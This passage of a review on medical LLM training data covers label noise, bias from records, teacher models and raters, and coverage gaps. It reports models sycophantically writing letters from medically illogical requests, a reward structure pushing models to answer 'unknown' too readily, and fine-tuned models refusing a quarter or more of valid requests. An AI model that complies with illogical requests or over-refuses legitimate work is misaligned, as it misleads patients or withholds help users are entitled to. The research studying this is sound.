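The cheapest remedy is to delete suspicious labels automatically. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DPF-CM*, a method for preparing Chinese medical training data, took 6,000 questions and had a model write five answers to each. Three other language models voted for the best and worst answers, which became a preference pair. The researchers then trained five reward models on these pairs, each from a different random starting point, and calculated the average gap for every pair:

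```
d = (1/5) · Σ_k [ r_k(preferred) − r_k(rejected) ]
```

r_k is the score from reward model k. A negative d means that the models, having learned from the whole dataset, disagree with the label on this pair. The method removes such pairs, and also those where d is very large, because the researchers consider the difference too obvious.

The idea works well for isolated mistakes. If a labeller accidentally chose the "bananas" answer to the potassium question, reward models trained on thousands of better labels would probably give that pair a negative d. But all five models learn from the same labels, so they pick up the same systematic errors. In the example with alarming answers, they would learn to prefer the worse answer in urgent cases. The filter could then delete the 42% of urgent pairs with correct labels and keep the wrong ones. Removing pairs with a very large d is also risky in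 medicine, because the difference between two answers may be most obvious when one of them is dangerous.

Huang and colleagues compared DPO with and without the filter. GPT-4 preferred the filtered model's answers in 45% of single-question comparisons and the unfiltered model's in 25%. For longer conversations, the figures were 26% and 12%, and most of the rest were ties. Accuracy on exam questions was almost the same, at 75.3% and 75.2%. GPT-4 evidently found the filtered model's answers better in style or content, but these tests don't show whether the deleted labels were wrong.

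Relabelling by majority keeps questions instead of deleting them, and the MedCalc-Bench audit provides rare evidence of its limits. Physicians answered 50 questions for which Gemini's runs had largely agreed on a new label, and they disagreed with 13 of those labels. Taking the majority answer from five runs of one model removes its random errors, but not the errors it makes every time because it misunderstands a scoring rule.

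When a physician disagreed with a new label on one of the 50 questions, Ye and colleagues looked through Gemini's reasoning for a systematic mistake and, if they found one, corrected other questions that used the same calculator. This is probably the most efficient use of expert time. MedCalc-Bench has about 200 questions per calculator, so a physician who finds a fault in one script can repair far more labels than one who reviews cases one by one. Checking the 55 scripts first would have been sensible even before the audit.

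### Allowing "cannot be determined"

Unanswerable questions can't be corrected with a new number, so Ye and colleagues recommend keeping them and changing the label to "unknown". This gives the model practice at recognizing when a needed value, such as an albumin level, is missing, which deleting the questions would not. The instructions must also allow "unknown" as an answer, and those used by Ye and colleagues told the model to give it sparingly.

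The reward can make a model decline too often. If a model has a 30% chance of calculating a difficult score correctly and assigns a 35% probability to the question being unanswerable, answering "unknown" gives the higher expected reward, even though the question probably has an answer. Developers therefore need to track how often a model declines questions it could have answered, as well as how often it invents a number.

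Guo and colleagues use a similar label in their training data, where descriptions mark missing details as "unknown". They also tested how adding a fifth option to multiple-choice questions affects scores. Three models averaged 58.6% with four options, 56.5% with an ordinary fifth option, and 48.7% when the fifth option was "none of the above". The researchers conclude that the usual format lets models succeed by elimination. But if the correct answer was still among the other four options, the drop would instead mean that the models chose "none of the above" too readily.

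### Publishing corrections

MedCalc-Bench's developers released two revised versions in November 2025 and started another, MedCalc-Bench-Verified, in December. Ye and colleagues estimate that version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the original test questions and labels. In the release notes, the developers mention fixes to calculators and mismatched cases but don't explain in detail how they chose or checked the new material. Because so much changed at once, researchers can't tell whether a model's score moved because its answers improved or because the questions and labels were different.

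Old versions also stay in use. Anthropic published MedCalc-Bench scores for its Claude models in January 2026, after the revisions had appeared. When Ye and colleagues tried to reproduce those scores, they came much closer with the original version than with version 1.2.

Some labels that are correct today will need changing when clinical guidance changes. For example, doctors compare opioids by converting each dose into an equivalent amount of morphine. Older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention multiplied methadone doses above 60 mg a day by 12, while the current guidance multiplies them by 4.7. A dose of 80 mg a day therefore converts to 960 mg of morphine under the old rule and 376 mg under the new one, and some US states still publish the old figures. A dataset that records only "960" doesn't show which guideline the label depends on. If it also recorded the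 rule and its date, developers could find and update every affected label when the guidance changed, though they would still have to retrain any model trained on the old labels.

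## Biases carried by records, teacher models and raters

A dataset is biased when its errors fall mostly on one group of patients or consistently favour one style of answer, and a model trained on it may become biased too. The bias can come from the doctors who wrote the records, the teacher model that generated the examples or the people who compared the answers. Researchers can find it by examining the data. To show that it changes a model, they also have to train on corrected data and compare the results, which they do much less often.

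### Undertreatment as the reference label

Emergency department staff record an urgency level for each patient, which makes a convenient reference label for a triage dataset. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which staff misjudged about a third of the most urgent cases. Black men were 41% more likely than white women to be rated less urgent than they were. The comparison mixes race with sex, so it doesn't show how much each contributed, but a model fine-tuned on those labels would learn to repeat the pattern.

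The clearest example of a skewed label changing a model comes from a prediction algorithm, not a language model, whose developers used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how much care they needed. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Echoes of Biases* that Black patients spent less because of social and economic barriers, so the algorithm treated them as healthier than equally sick white patients. Fortune (2023) reported that the same algorithm was predicting the needs of 70 million people across the US. An audit like the one that exposed MedCalc-Bench's errors might have found nothing wrong, because every cost figure could have been accurate.

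### Race-adjusted formulas

Some clinical formulas give different results for Black patients. A widely used 2009 formula for kidney function multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. If a Black patient and a non-Black patient had the same age, sex and blood test, the formula could give about 64 for the Black patient and 55 for the other. Doctors treat a lasting result below 60 as a sign of kidney disease, so only the non-Black patient's result would fall in that range.

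```
recorded as white:  55
recorded as Black:  55 × 1.159 = 64
```

Older formulas for estimating kidney function adjusted for race, giving Black patients a higher estimate than other patients of the same age and sex with the same blood test result. Their kidney disease could therefore appear milder, and they may see a specialist later. US kidney specialists recommended a formula without race in 2021. MIMIC-III, an older version of the MIMIC hospital database, covers 2001 to 2012, so any race-adjusted results in its notes predate that change. A question and answer built from such a note could match the record exactly and still teach a model the abandoned adjustment.

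*Same child, different risk* (2026) cites a test in which four major commercial language models repeated debunked claims from race-based medicine. The test can't show whether the models learned these claims from records, textbooks or web pages. Errors from race-based formulas are at least easy to correct where the record includes the inputs, because a script can recalculate the result.

### Stigmatising language in notes

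Clinicians' attitudes are harder to find in records than formulas are. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that found stigmatising language in 42.8% to 59.1% of several types of note, including the discharge summaries that developers like to use. Liu and colleagues found it in only about 21% of MIMIC-III notes, using a list of 33 words and phrases such as "noncompliant" and "drug seeking". Rates depend heavily on how stigmatising language is defined. The list came from *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou, 2022), which analysed one hospital's admission notes and found significantly more of this language in notes about Black patients.

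Liu and colleagues also trained models to predict deaths in hospital from intensive care notes, with and without the listed words. The table gives the F1 scores of models that used notes from the first 24 hours. "Well-connected" clinicians are those who shared the most patients with colleagues.

| Words removed | White patients | Black patients | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.11 | 61.14 | −2.97 |
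| All listed words | 63.78 | 63.73 | −0.05 |
| Only those by well-connected clinicians | 64.04 | 68.71 | +4.67 |

Removing every listed word nearly closed the gap, mostly by improving predictions for Black patients. This is direct evidence that wording in training notes can affect a model's fairness, but the result in the last row weakens it. Liu and colleagues prefer that version because it scored highest, yet it reversed the gap and made it larger than it was with the original notes. Chance probably plays a large part, because that version also removed fewer words but moved a score by five points more.

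The cleaning also had a drawback. For models trained on the full notes, overall F1 rose from 64.7 to 66.4, but the accuracy and recall figures together imply that the models caught only about 34% of deaths, down from 46%, while raising fewer false alarms. A different alarm threshold might have caught some of the missed deaths.

In one example from Liu and colleagues, a man fell down some steps, lost consciousness and was "very combative" when he woke. He later died. Masking "combative" raised the model's estimated probability of death from 48% to 60%, so they count the word as harmful. But aggression after a head injury can be a symptom of brain damage, and a keyword filter would delete the word along with real insults. The list also includes "compliant" and "adherent", which usually describe patients who are following their treatment.

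### How models read such notes

Stigmatising language in patient records can change recent models' decisions. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, wrote neutral cases about sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, then replaced up to 21 phrases in each with stigmatising ones. For example, "still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'" Vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same. All nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tended to choose less intensive care for the rewritten cases. One stigmatising sentence was enough to shift their decisions, and phrases that expressed doubt had the largest effect on treatment.

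Less intensive care isn't always worse. In the sickle cell case, for example, the top-scoring option was a large dose of a strong opioid. Some replacements also removed information, as when "about 8–10 pain crises per year" became "in our ED frequently". But these details are unlikely to explain a shift that appeared in all nine models.

Huang and colleagues did not train any models, so their results don't show that the models learned to react this way from clinical notes. The results still matter for training data, because developers often have a teacher model write answers from notes. If a note casts doubt on a patient's pain, the teacher model may recommend weaker treatment. That recommendation then becomes an answer to imitate in the dataset, and searching the answers for stigmatising words would not detect the bias.

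Huang and colleagues tested the most affected model for each condition on notes that a model had first rewritten in neutral language. This helped less than letting the model reason at length before deciding, which reduced the shift but didn't remove it.

### The patients GPT-4 invents

A teacher model that writes its own cases also determines the patients' demographics. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, asked GPT-4 for 1,000 cases of each of 18 diseases and compared the patients' demographics with US figures. GPT-4 is now an old model, but it wrote AlpaCare's instructions and labelled UltraMedical's preferences.

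Sarcoidosis is an inflammatory disease that is more common in women and in people of African ancestry, but 97% of the sarcoidosis patients GPT-4 invented were Black and 81% were Black women. Among the rheumatoid arthritis patients whose gender it specified, 97% were women. For colon cancer and COVID-19, which affect both sexes about equally, it wrote mostly about men. It generally included too few Hispanic and Asian patients, but too many in cases of hepatitis B and tuberculosis.

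GPT-4 often exaggerated a real difference, which can mislead a model trained on the cases. Suppose women make up 75% of the people with some disease but 97% of the generated cases. A man has symptoms that, with the correct figures, would give him a 20% chance of having it. If a model takes the generated frequencies at face value and everything else stays the same, its estimate becomes

```
true odds for the man    = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25
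learned odds             = 0.25 × (0.03 / 0.25) = 0.03
learned probability      = 0.03 / 1.03 ≈ 3%
```

Real models also learn from other text, so the effect would probably be smaller. Zack and colleagues warned that generated cases could distort models trained on them, but they didn't train a model to measure the distortion.

Changing the prompts did not correct the cases. Asking GPT-4 to consider how common the disease is in each group made little difference. When asked to avoid bias, it generated too many women and Black patients for every disease.

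Developers can instead rebalance the finished dataset by giving each group a weight equal to its true share divided by its share of the data. In the example above, each man's case would get a weight of 0.25/0.03, or 8.3, and each woman's a weight of 0.77. The weighted proportions are then correct, but the 30 men in 1,000 cases stand in for a quarter of all patients, and a mistake in one man's case counts about eight times as much as it would without weighting. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 weighted cases carry about as much information as 375 unweighted ones. Fixing each patient's age, sex and ethnicity before the teacher writes the case avoids this loss. Neither method prevents the teacher from describing the patients in stereotyped ways.

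Newer teacher models have their own biases. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) tested three Chinese models and found that Baichuan under-represented ethnic minorities in generated cases more than the other two did. Output from Qwen, the model family used to write FineMedLM-o1's training instructions and many of the answers, suggested that women needed less pain medication. It is unknown whether FineMedLM-o1 inherited this tendency.

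### The same case with a different patient

Researchers test a model's decisions for bias by changing only the patient's demographic details and comparing the answers. Zack and colleagues tested GPT-4 this way on 19 teaching cases, and in seven of them the patient's race or gender significantly affected how highly it ranked the correct diagnosis. In one of the seven, a sexually active teenager had a sore throat caused by mononucleosis. GPT-4 ranked mononucleosis first for every white patient, but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. It ranked gonorrhoea first for the rest.

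GPT-4 didn't do consistently worse for any one group, and some results contradicted the usual stereotypes. For example, it was more likely to agree that a white man was exaggerating his pain than that a Black, Hispanic or Asian patient was. An average over all cases can therefore hide large errors in individual ones.

*Nature Medicine* published a much larger test in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), nine models assessed 1,000 emergency cases, each presented with 32 different patient backgrounds, and made more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models more often recommended CT or MRI scans for patients described as having a high income, and more often recommended no further tests for those described as having a low income. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health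 assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups.

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, used 500 cases and compared each labelled version with one that gave no demographic details. Labels such as "Black" and "unhoused" raised the urgency score by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment if the patient was labelled unhoused.

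Comparing a note that labels the patient with one that doesn't could overstate the label's effect in ordinary use. Doctors rarely mention a patient's sexual orientation in a note about chest pain unless they think it matters, so a model may treat the mention itself as a clue, though this wouldn't excuse the recommendation. Comparing high with low income avoids the problem because both versions contain a label.

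Newer models may be less sensitive to some labels. Huang and colleagues tested each case with 128 combinations of name, age, gender and race or sexual orientation, and these details affected decisions far less than stigmatising language did. But the researchers didn't vary income or housing, which had some of the largest effects in the earlier study. Results for older models also conflict. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025), a systematic review, includes a study that found no significant racial difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy.

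### When the answer should differ

A model that ignored demographics would also make mistakes. Zack and colleagues left out cases of lower abdominal pain because the list of likely causes should differ between women and men. As an example of how ancestry can matter, Liu and colleagues cite a gene variant that can cause iron overload and is common in northern Europeans but absent in nonwhite populations.

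Even a real difference between groups may be a poor guide to an individual. Liu and colleagues also cite figures showing that 54% of white people, 34% of Black people and 14% of East Asians break down certain drugs slowly, which raises their risk of side effects. A model that assumed every white patient breaks these drugs down slowly would be wrong about 46% of them, and one that assumed no East Asian patient does would be wrong about 14%. A genetic test would be much more reliable than either assumption.

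Paired cases are harder to use for training because a patient's demographic details sometimes should affect the answer. The method copies an example and changes only those details, keeping the answer the same, so that the model learns to ignore them. Changing the patient's race should leave the advice on the potassium question unchanged, but changing the sex of a patient with abdominal pain may mean adding a pregnancy test. A clinician therefore has to decide which details may affect each answer, and software that swaps them automatically will get some cases wrong.

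*A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models* describes a study in which adding altered copies reduced gender bias in the classification of clinical notes without reducing accuracy. The review also reports that adversarial debiasing, which trains a model to keep a second model from detecting group membership, only partly reduced disparities in another clinical model. Neither result shows how well a model would give advice after such training.

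Copying each example across different patient backgrounds is easy but multiplies the training data. With 32 backgrounds, 10,000 examples become 320,000. Copying also doesn't correct a bad original answer. If a doctor undertreated a Black patient's pain and the developer copies the answer to every other group, the model learns to undertreat pain in all groups.

### What raters reward

Raters can see at once whether an answer is long, confident or kind, but checking whether it is correct takes time and expertise. Preference and correctness diverged in the tests of AlpaCare and DPF-CM described earlier. However, neither test isolated the effect of length or tone, and a helpful answer may have real advantages besides being correct.

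A small change to the Bradley-Terry formula shows how a preference for length could distort the labels:

```
P(a preferred to b) = σ( ΔQ + b · ΔL )
```

In this model, the probability that raters prefer answer a is σ(ΔQ + bΔL), where σ is the logistic function, ΔQ is the answer's lead in medical quality, ΔL is its extra length in hundreds of words, and b is the weight raters give to length. With a quality lead of 1.0 and equal lengths, raters choose the better answer 73% of the time. If b is 0.5 and the worse answer is 300 words longer, the sum falls to 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, and raters choose the better answer only 38% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices will score longer answers higher, and the language model will learn to write them.

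A developer can estimate b along with quality, then leave out the length term when scoring answers. This works only if the dataset contains enough long, poor answers and short, good ones. If longer answers are nearly always more complete, the developer can't separate the effect of length from that of completeness, and the correction may remove credit for naming the emergency symptoms.

When raters score correctness and style separately, dataset builders don't have to guess which one drove a preference. ProMedical's rubrics come close to this, and splitting its pairs by criterion brought a modest gain. But separate scoring requires raters to make several judgements per pair instead of one, and a rater who likes an answer's tone may also give it a higher score for correctness.

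A warm answer can be a medical mistake. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (2026) gives the example of a patient who asks whether touching a door handle could have given them HIV. A soothing answer that discusses the unlikely possibilities may feel kind, but repeated reassurance can reinforce the fear that treatment is meant to weaken. A rater who sees only one exchange is unlikely to notice this harm. The paper is a theoretical framework and doesn't measure how often raters prefer such answers.

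### Agreeing to illogical requests

Models trained on human ratings also tend to agree with users, which is called sycophancy. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* argues that sycophancy can result from taking helpfulness to an extreme, because an answer seems more helpful when it assumes the user is right.

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave models requests that made no medical sense. They told the models that a brand-name drug had new side effects and asked for a letter urging people to take the generic version instead. The two are the same drug, and earlier tests had shown that the models could match the names almost perfectly. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still wrote the letter for all 50 drugs. Llama3-8B complied 47 times, and Llama3-70B, the most resistant model, complied more than half the time.

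Better prompts helped the larger models most. When the researchers told the models they could refuse and reminded them to recall how the drugs were related, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and gave the right reason in 47 of 50 cases. Llama3-8B refused far more often than before, but usually didn't explain what was wrong.

The researchers then fine-tuned the two smallest models on 300 illogical requests, paired with answers that larger models had written after getting both hints. They tested the tuned models on 100 requests about cancer drugs that weren't in the training data.

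| Model | Refused before | Refused after | Refused with the right reason, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 100% | 79% |
| Llama3-8B | 30% | 99% | 70% |

The improvement also carried over to requests about singers, writers and places with two names, and scores on general and medical benchmarks hardly changed. Chen and colleagues estimate that training the Llama model would cost less than $10. This is one of the clearest demonstrations in the field that a small dataset can change a model's behaviour, and it suggests that a few hundred biased examples could harm a model to a similar degree.

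As a side effect, the fine-tuned models refused some reasonable requests. Of 20 such requests, including ten based on real drug safety recalls, GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama3-8B with only 12. Refusing a quarter or more of valid requests is a serious fault, even allowing for the small sample, and a refusal to write about a genuine recall could leave patients taking an unsafe drug. Chen and colleagues, however, write that the training did not lead to over-rejection, since the models largely complied and explained their refusals.

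The likely cause is that every training request was illogical, so the models could lower their loss by refusing anything similar. Pairing each illogical request with a valid one about two different drugs would make the models check whether the names refer to the same drug. Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

The experiment also doesn't prove that raters caused the original problem, because it didn't test models before they were trained on human ratings. Ordinary instruction data could have caused it too, since nearly every example shows a model doing what the user asked.

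## Patients, languages and tasks the data leaves out

A model can fail with patients, languages and tasks that its training dataset rarely or never contains, even if every label in the dataset is right. To find these gaps, a developer has to decide which patients, languages and tasks the dataset should contain and then count the examples of each, because reading through the examples won't reveal what is missing.

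The table below is a template for doing that, filled in for three of the better-documented medical collections. *Enabling doctor-centric medical AI with LLMs through workflow-aligned tasks and benchmarks* (Xie, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DoctorFLAN, a Chinese instruction dataset for models that assist doctors. *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) contains health questions from contributors in 16 African countries. Zheng and colleagues built ClinConsensus, a Chinese test set. A dash means the main published breakdowns don't count examples this way.

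| Examples by | DoctorFLAN | AfriMed-QA | ClinConsensus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients' age, sex and background | – | – | – |
| Country and language | China; Chinese | 16 African countries; English | China; Chinese |
| Specialty | 27 | 32 | 36 |
| Stage of care | 22 tasks, from triage to follow-up | – | 12 kinds of task, from reading charts to follow-up |
| Severity | – | – | – |
| Type of user | Doctors | 10,000 consumer questions, 5,275 exam-style | 1,496 professional, 1,004 lay |
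| Length of conversation | One turn | One turn | One turn |
| Enough information to answer | – | – | – |

ClinConsensus does grade its cases by difficulty, but a heart attack can be severe and easy to recognise.

The STANDING Together recommendations, an international consensus on documenting health datasets published in December 2024, ask dataset makers to state which groups of people the data represents and which are missing. AfriMed-QA reports that 56% of the 621 people who wrote its questions were women, but that figure doesn't describe the patients in the questions. Zheng and colleagues could find no published figures for the languages of HealthBench's conversations or for the split between lay and professional users.

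It is clearer which patients are represented in datasets made from hospital records, but their range is narrow. Most of these datasets draw on MIMIC, whose records come from a single hospital in Boston, so conditions that hospital rarely treats are scarce in those datasets. Guidelines don't fill every gap either. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes that good care often departs from the standard pathway, particularly for older patients with several conditions.

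A dataset can cover every specialty and every task but still lack examples of many combinations. DoctorFLAN's 27 specialties and 22 tasks make 594 combinations, with an average of about 155 of its 91,776 training examples for each. Dividing the examples further by three levels of severity and by whether the request contains enough information would make 3,564 combinations, with an average of about 26 examples each. Real data isn't spread evenly, so many combinations would have no examples.

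### Tasks beyond the first consultation

Many Chinese medical dialogue sets come from online consultations, which mostly take place before a diagnosis. Xie and colleagues argue that models trained on them learn little about the rest of a doctor's work. KUAKE-QIC, an existing dataset they treat as typical, covers only five of the 22 tasks in DoctorFLAN.

The researchers drew up the 22 tasks with 16 medical experts, then surveyed doctors at 13 large hospitals. The 71 doctors who gave valid responses rated most of the tasks above 4 out of 5 for how much a language model would help, and no more than five proposed the same additional task. People tend to approve a list they are given, so the survey is better evidence that the tasks are useful than that the list is complete. Of the 71 doctors, 33 already used language models at work. The reported complaints seem to come from those 33, 16 of whom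 had received wrong answers.

DoctorFLAN's tasks are broader than its sources. Its examples come mainly from exam questions, an online medical encyclopaedia and existing datasets. Software sorted them into tasks by matching patterns in the text, and GPT-4 wrote fuller answers. Three medical professionals reviewed 1,050 of the answers, and the researchers report that all were correct. But the reviewers could revise answers, so it is unclear whether the perfect score applies to the answers before or after revision.

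Xie and colleagues trained Baichuan2-7B, an open Chinese model, on the dataset and compared the result with the developer's chat version, using GPT-4 to score the answers.

| Stage of care | Chat version | After DoctorFLAN training | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before diagnosis | 6.32 | 8.48 | 2.16 |
| Diagnosis | 6.36 | 8.01 | 1.65 |
| Treatment | 6.34 | 8.23 | 1.89 |
| After treatment | 7.70 | 8.80 | 1.10 |

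These gains are large, but they don't fit the idea that training on the missing tasks caused them. The biggest gain came before diagnosis, the stage that older datasets already cover, and a second model showed the same pattern. That stage has only one task, triage, with 25 test questions, so the result may be partly due to chance. GPT-4 also wrote many of the training answers and may have scored answers in its own style higher. Human evaluators' scores rose less, from 6.69 to 7.83. The training mixture also included 101,000 general examples and 51,000 exam questions, so it is hard to tell how much DoctorFLAN contributed.

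### What counts as a good answer locally

Medically sound advice can still be wrong for the patient's country. ClinConsensus draws on a bank of 73 general criteria, several of which apply only in China. Under these, an answer should prefer Chinese guidelines to foreign ones, avoid drugs that the Chinese regulator hasn't approved, and direct the patient to the right level of hospital. HealthBench doesn't cover specifically Chinese guidelines. Zheng and colleagues compared only the design of the two sets, so they don't show how much worse a model trained on HealthBench's rubrics does in China.

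Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, tried to measure the mismatch for Japan. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash sort HealthBench's content by whether it applied there. It judged 82% of the conversations directly applicable, but only 39% of what the researchers call rubric criteria. That second figure is easy to misread. The counts behind it add up to 5,000, the number of conversations, whereas HealthBench has 48,562 criteria. Gemini therefore seems to have judged each conversation's rubric as a whole, and one local detail could be enough to fail it. With 11 criteria per rubric, an independent 8% chance that each needs changing would leave only 40% of rubrics untouched:

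```
0.92^11 ≈ 0.40
```

The share of individual criteria that don't suit Japan could be below 10%, but no Japanese physicians checked the classification. GPT-4.1's overall score fell from 0.479 in English to 0.446 in Japanese, with one of the largest drops in questions about global health.

Even a few mismatched criteria can do harm when developers use rubrics as training rewards. *Beyond the Rubric* (2025) examined answers from Myna Bolo, an Indian chatbot for sexual and reproductive health. Some answers lost points on HealthBench because they referred to Indian laws or prices. Using the same rubric as a reward would train the model away from the answers that Indian patients need.

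Switching to published guidelines helps only if the guidelines cover the regions that existing data leaves out. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) assembled 32,155 recommendations, 63% of them from Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany. Kenyan researchers have criticised HealthBench for neglecting tropical diseases and proposed an alternative based on Kenyan, South African and World Health Organization guidelines. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), the researchers have not run an evaluation with it.

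### African questions and African training data

AfriMed-QA is a large attempt to collect such material directly. Olatunji and colleagues paid contributors $5 to $100 an hour, depending on the contributor's expertise and the task, and limited each to 300 questions. Contributors had to use African sources and avoid preparation material for US exams. In 2024, GPT-4o got 79% of the expert multiple-choice questions right, about nine points below its score on the US questions in MedQA.

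The researchers suggest that the gap may reflect models' mostly Western training data. But the two exams could simply differ in difficulty, and one result suggests they do. Trainees wrote most of the questions that mentioned African places, and models did relatively well on those and worse on the experts' questions. Scores have since risen, and *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) lists results of up to 85.7% on the multiple-choice questions.

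AfriMed-QA is entirely in English, and more than 60% of its expert multiple-choice questions come from West Africa. Only 5,444 of its 15,275 questions have human answers and explanations, so developers would have to write many more answers before using the whole set for supervised fine-tuning. The consumer questions are partly imagined, because contributors wrote them in response to prompts about situations such as a roommate having stomach pain.

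Datasets need finer categories of user than "doctor" and "patient". *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that most primary care in Kenya is delivered by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. *IyàwóBench* (2026) created 200 synthetic cases of patients with fever in Nigeria from the statistics of 1,200 real visits to 19 primary health centres. This preserves the local mix of illnesses better than translating a US exam would, though all the centres are in one state.

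Collecting local data doesn't guarantee a better model. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026), Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.1-8B for use in Nigeria, and two Nigerian physicians rated the answers without knowing which model produced them.

| | Maternal health | Vaccination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training examples | Over 36,000 | Over 9,000 |
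| Main difference in sources | About 32% curated by a clinician | About 89% written by GPT-4o from web pages |
| Change in overall rating | +4.9% | −5.2% |
| Change in critical issues | −50% | +192% |

Ajibade and colleagues attribute the difference to data quality, which is plausible, but the vaccination set was also a quarter of the size and covered a different subject. They could have tested their explanation with a version of the maternal dataset that left out the clinician's material. The result does at least show that a dataset with local sources and local wording is not always an improvement.

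### Translation adds a language, not a place

The quickest way to cover a new language is to translate existing examples. *Labadain-MedQA* (2026) translated English flash cards and patient information into Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale, turning about 46,000 screened entries from 11 existing datasets into more than 800,000 entries in 20 languages. They then fine-tuned small models on 12 of the languages. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy rose from 43.8% to 62.2%, with especially large gains in languages such as Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu.

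This is good evidence that translated examples can help a model use medical knowledge in a language it handles poorly, but weaker evidence about patients, because the tests are translations from the same collections. Translation quality is also least certain for the languages where the need is greatest. The system's medical dictionary covered eight languages, all with plentiful text. Experts checked samples in Swahili and Yoruba, but Wolof and Zulu weren't among the six languages in the formal quality check.

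A US exam question translated into Yoruba still describes a US patient with access to US tests and drugs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that regional diseases and social context need separate attention. Local exams are one source of such content. *PeruMedQA* (2025) found that a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on Peruvian exam questions rivalled a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Rare conditions

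If a dataset is a random sample of patients, simple arithmetic shows how many cases of a condition to expect:

```
expected cases = n · f
chance of none = (1 − f)^n ≈ e^(−n·f)
```

Here n is the number of examples and f is the condition's frequency. In a set of 50,000, a condition that affects one patient in 2,000 should appear about 25 times. One that affects one in 100,000 has an expected count of 0.5, and there is a 61% chance that the set contains no case at all. Collecting more of the same data helps slowly:

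| Examples | Expected cases at 1 in 100,000 | Chance of none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 2,500,000 | 25 | Almost zero |

Even in the largest set in the table, the condition accounts for only one training example in 100,000, so common conditions still dominate the loss. If people with the condition never reach the hospital that supplies the records, f is zero and more records from that hospital will not help.

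Twenty-five cases of the more common condition may not be enough either. If 2% of those patients are pregnant, the expected number of pregnant patients is again 0.5, and the chance of having none is about 61%. A project that steers annotators toward common diagnoses, as one dermatologist described, would lose some of the few cases it had.

For any single condition, targeted collection is much cheaper than collecting nearly 2.5 million additional ordinary examples. ClinConsensus cost about RMB 640 (US$90) per case, so 25 cases would cost around RMB 16,000 (US$2,250) and take 250 to 500 hours of physicians' time. Specialists in a rare disease might charge more, and even at this rate, 25 cases for each of 6,000 rare diseases would cost about RMB 96 million, so developers have to choose which diseases to cover. Treatable conditions in which a delay causes lasting harm are a sensible place to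 start.

Adding cases also changes the frequencies the model learns. If 25 cases in a set of 50,000 are of a condition that affects one in 100,000 people, the condition looks about 50 times as common as it is. Pairing each case with several patients who have similar symptoms but an ordinary cause would teach the model to tell the two apart, and reduce the risk that it suggests the rare disease to everyone with those symptoms.

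### When the right reply isn't a direct answer

Some situations are common in practice but scarce in datasets. Small changes to the potassium question call for quite different replies:

| The patient writes | The recorded answer should |
| --- | --- |
| "My potassium is 5.8 and I take lisinopril." | Advise a call to the prescriber today |
| "My blood test was bad. Should I stop my tablets?" | Ask which result and which tablets, and advise against stopping them meanwhile |
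| "My potassium is 5.8 and my heart keeps fluttering." | Begin by sending the patient to an emergency department |
| "Work out my kidney function. I'm 64." | Decline to calculate, and name the missing blood result |

Exam questions rarely include the second or fourth situation because examiners supply the facts needed for an answer. Automatic filters can make the shortage worse. FineMedLM-o1's check for unanswerable instructions is sensible, but the same check applied to patients' messages would remove the examples in which a model should ask a question. One-turn datasets end before the patient replies, so they never show how the new information changes the advice.

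Existing models have trouble seeking context. In the English HealthBench results that Hisada and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4.1 scored 0.377 on this theme, its lowest score for any theme, compared with 0.661 on emergency referrals.

The criteria in ClinConsensus are a useful guide to writing the missing examples. They require an answer to list the information it lacks, but also to give whatever advice is safe without it. If the answer includes no question about that information, it should explain what to do in each likely case. Warning signs should come first, stated briefly and without background explanation that might distract the patient.

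The earlier experiments with "unknown" labels in MedCalc-Bench and with illogical drug requests provide some evidence that such examples change a model's behaviour, but neither tested whether a model would ask a useful question or recognise an emergency. Including similar cases that need an ordinary answer, like the first row of the table, should help prevent the over-refusal seen in the drug-request experiment.

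### Guidance that has changed

A finished dataset can also lose coverage when doctors change their practice. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) collected 512 medical questions whose answers had changed, and found that eight popular models scored higher against the older answers than the newer ones. A language model generated most of the labels, so individual items may be wrong, but the researchers also found models citing old reviews in their explanations.

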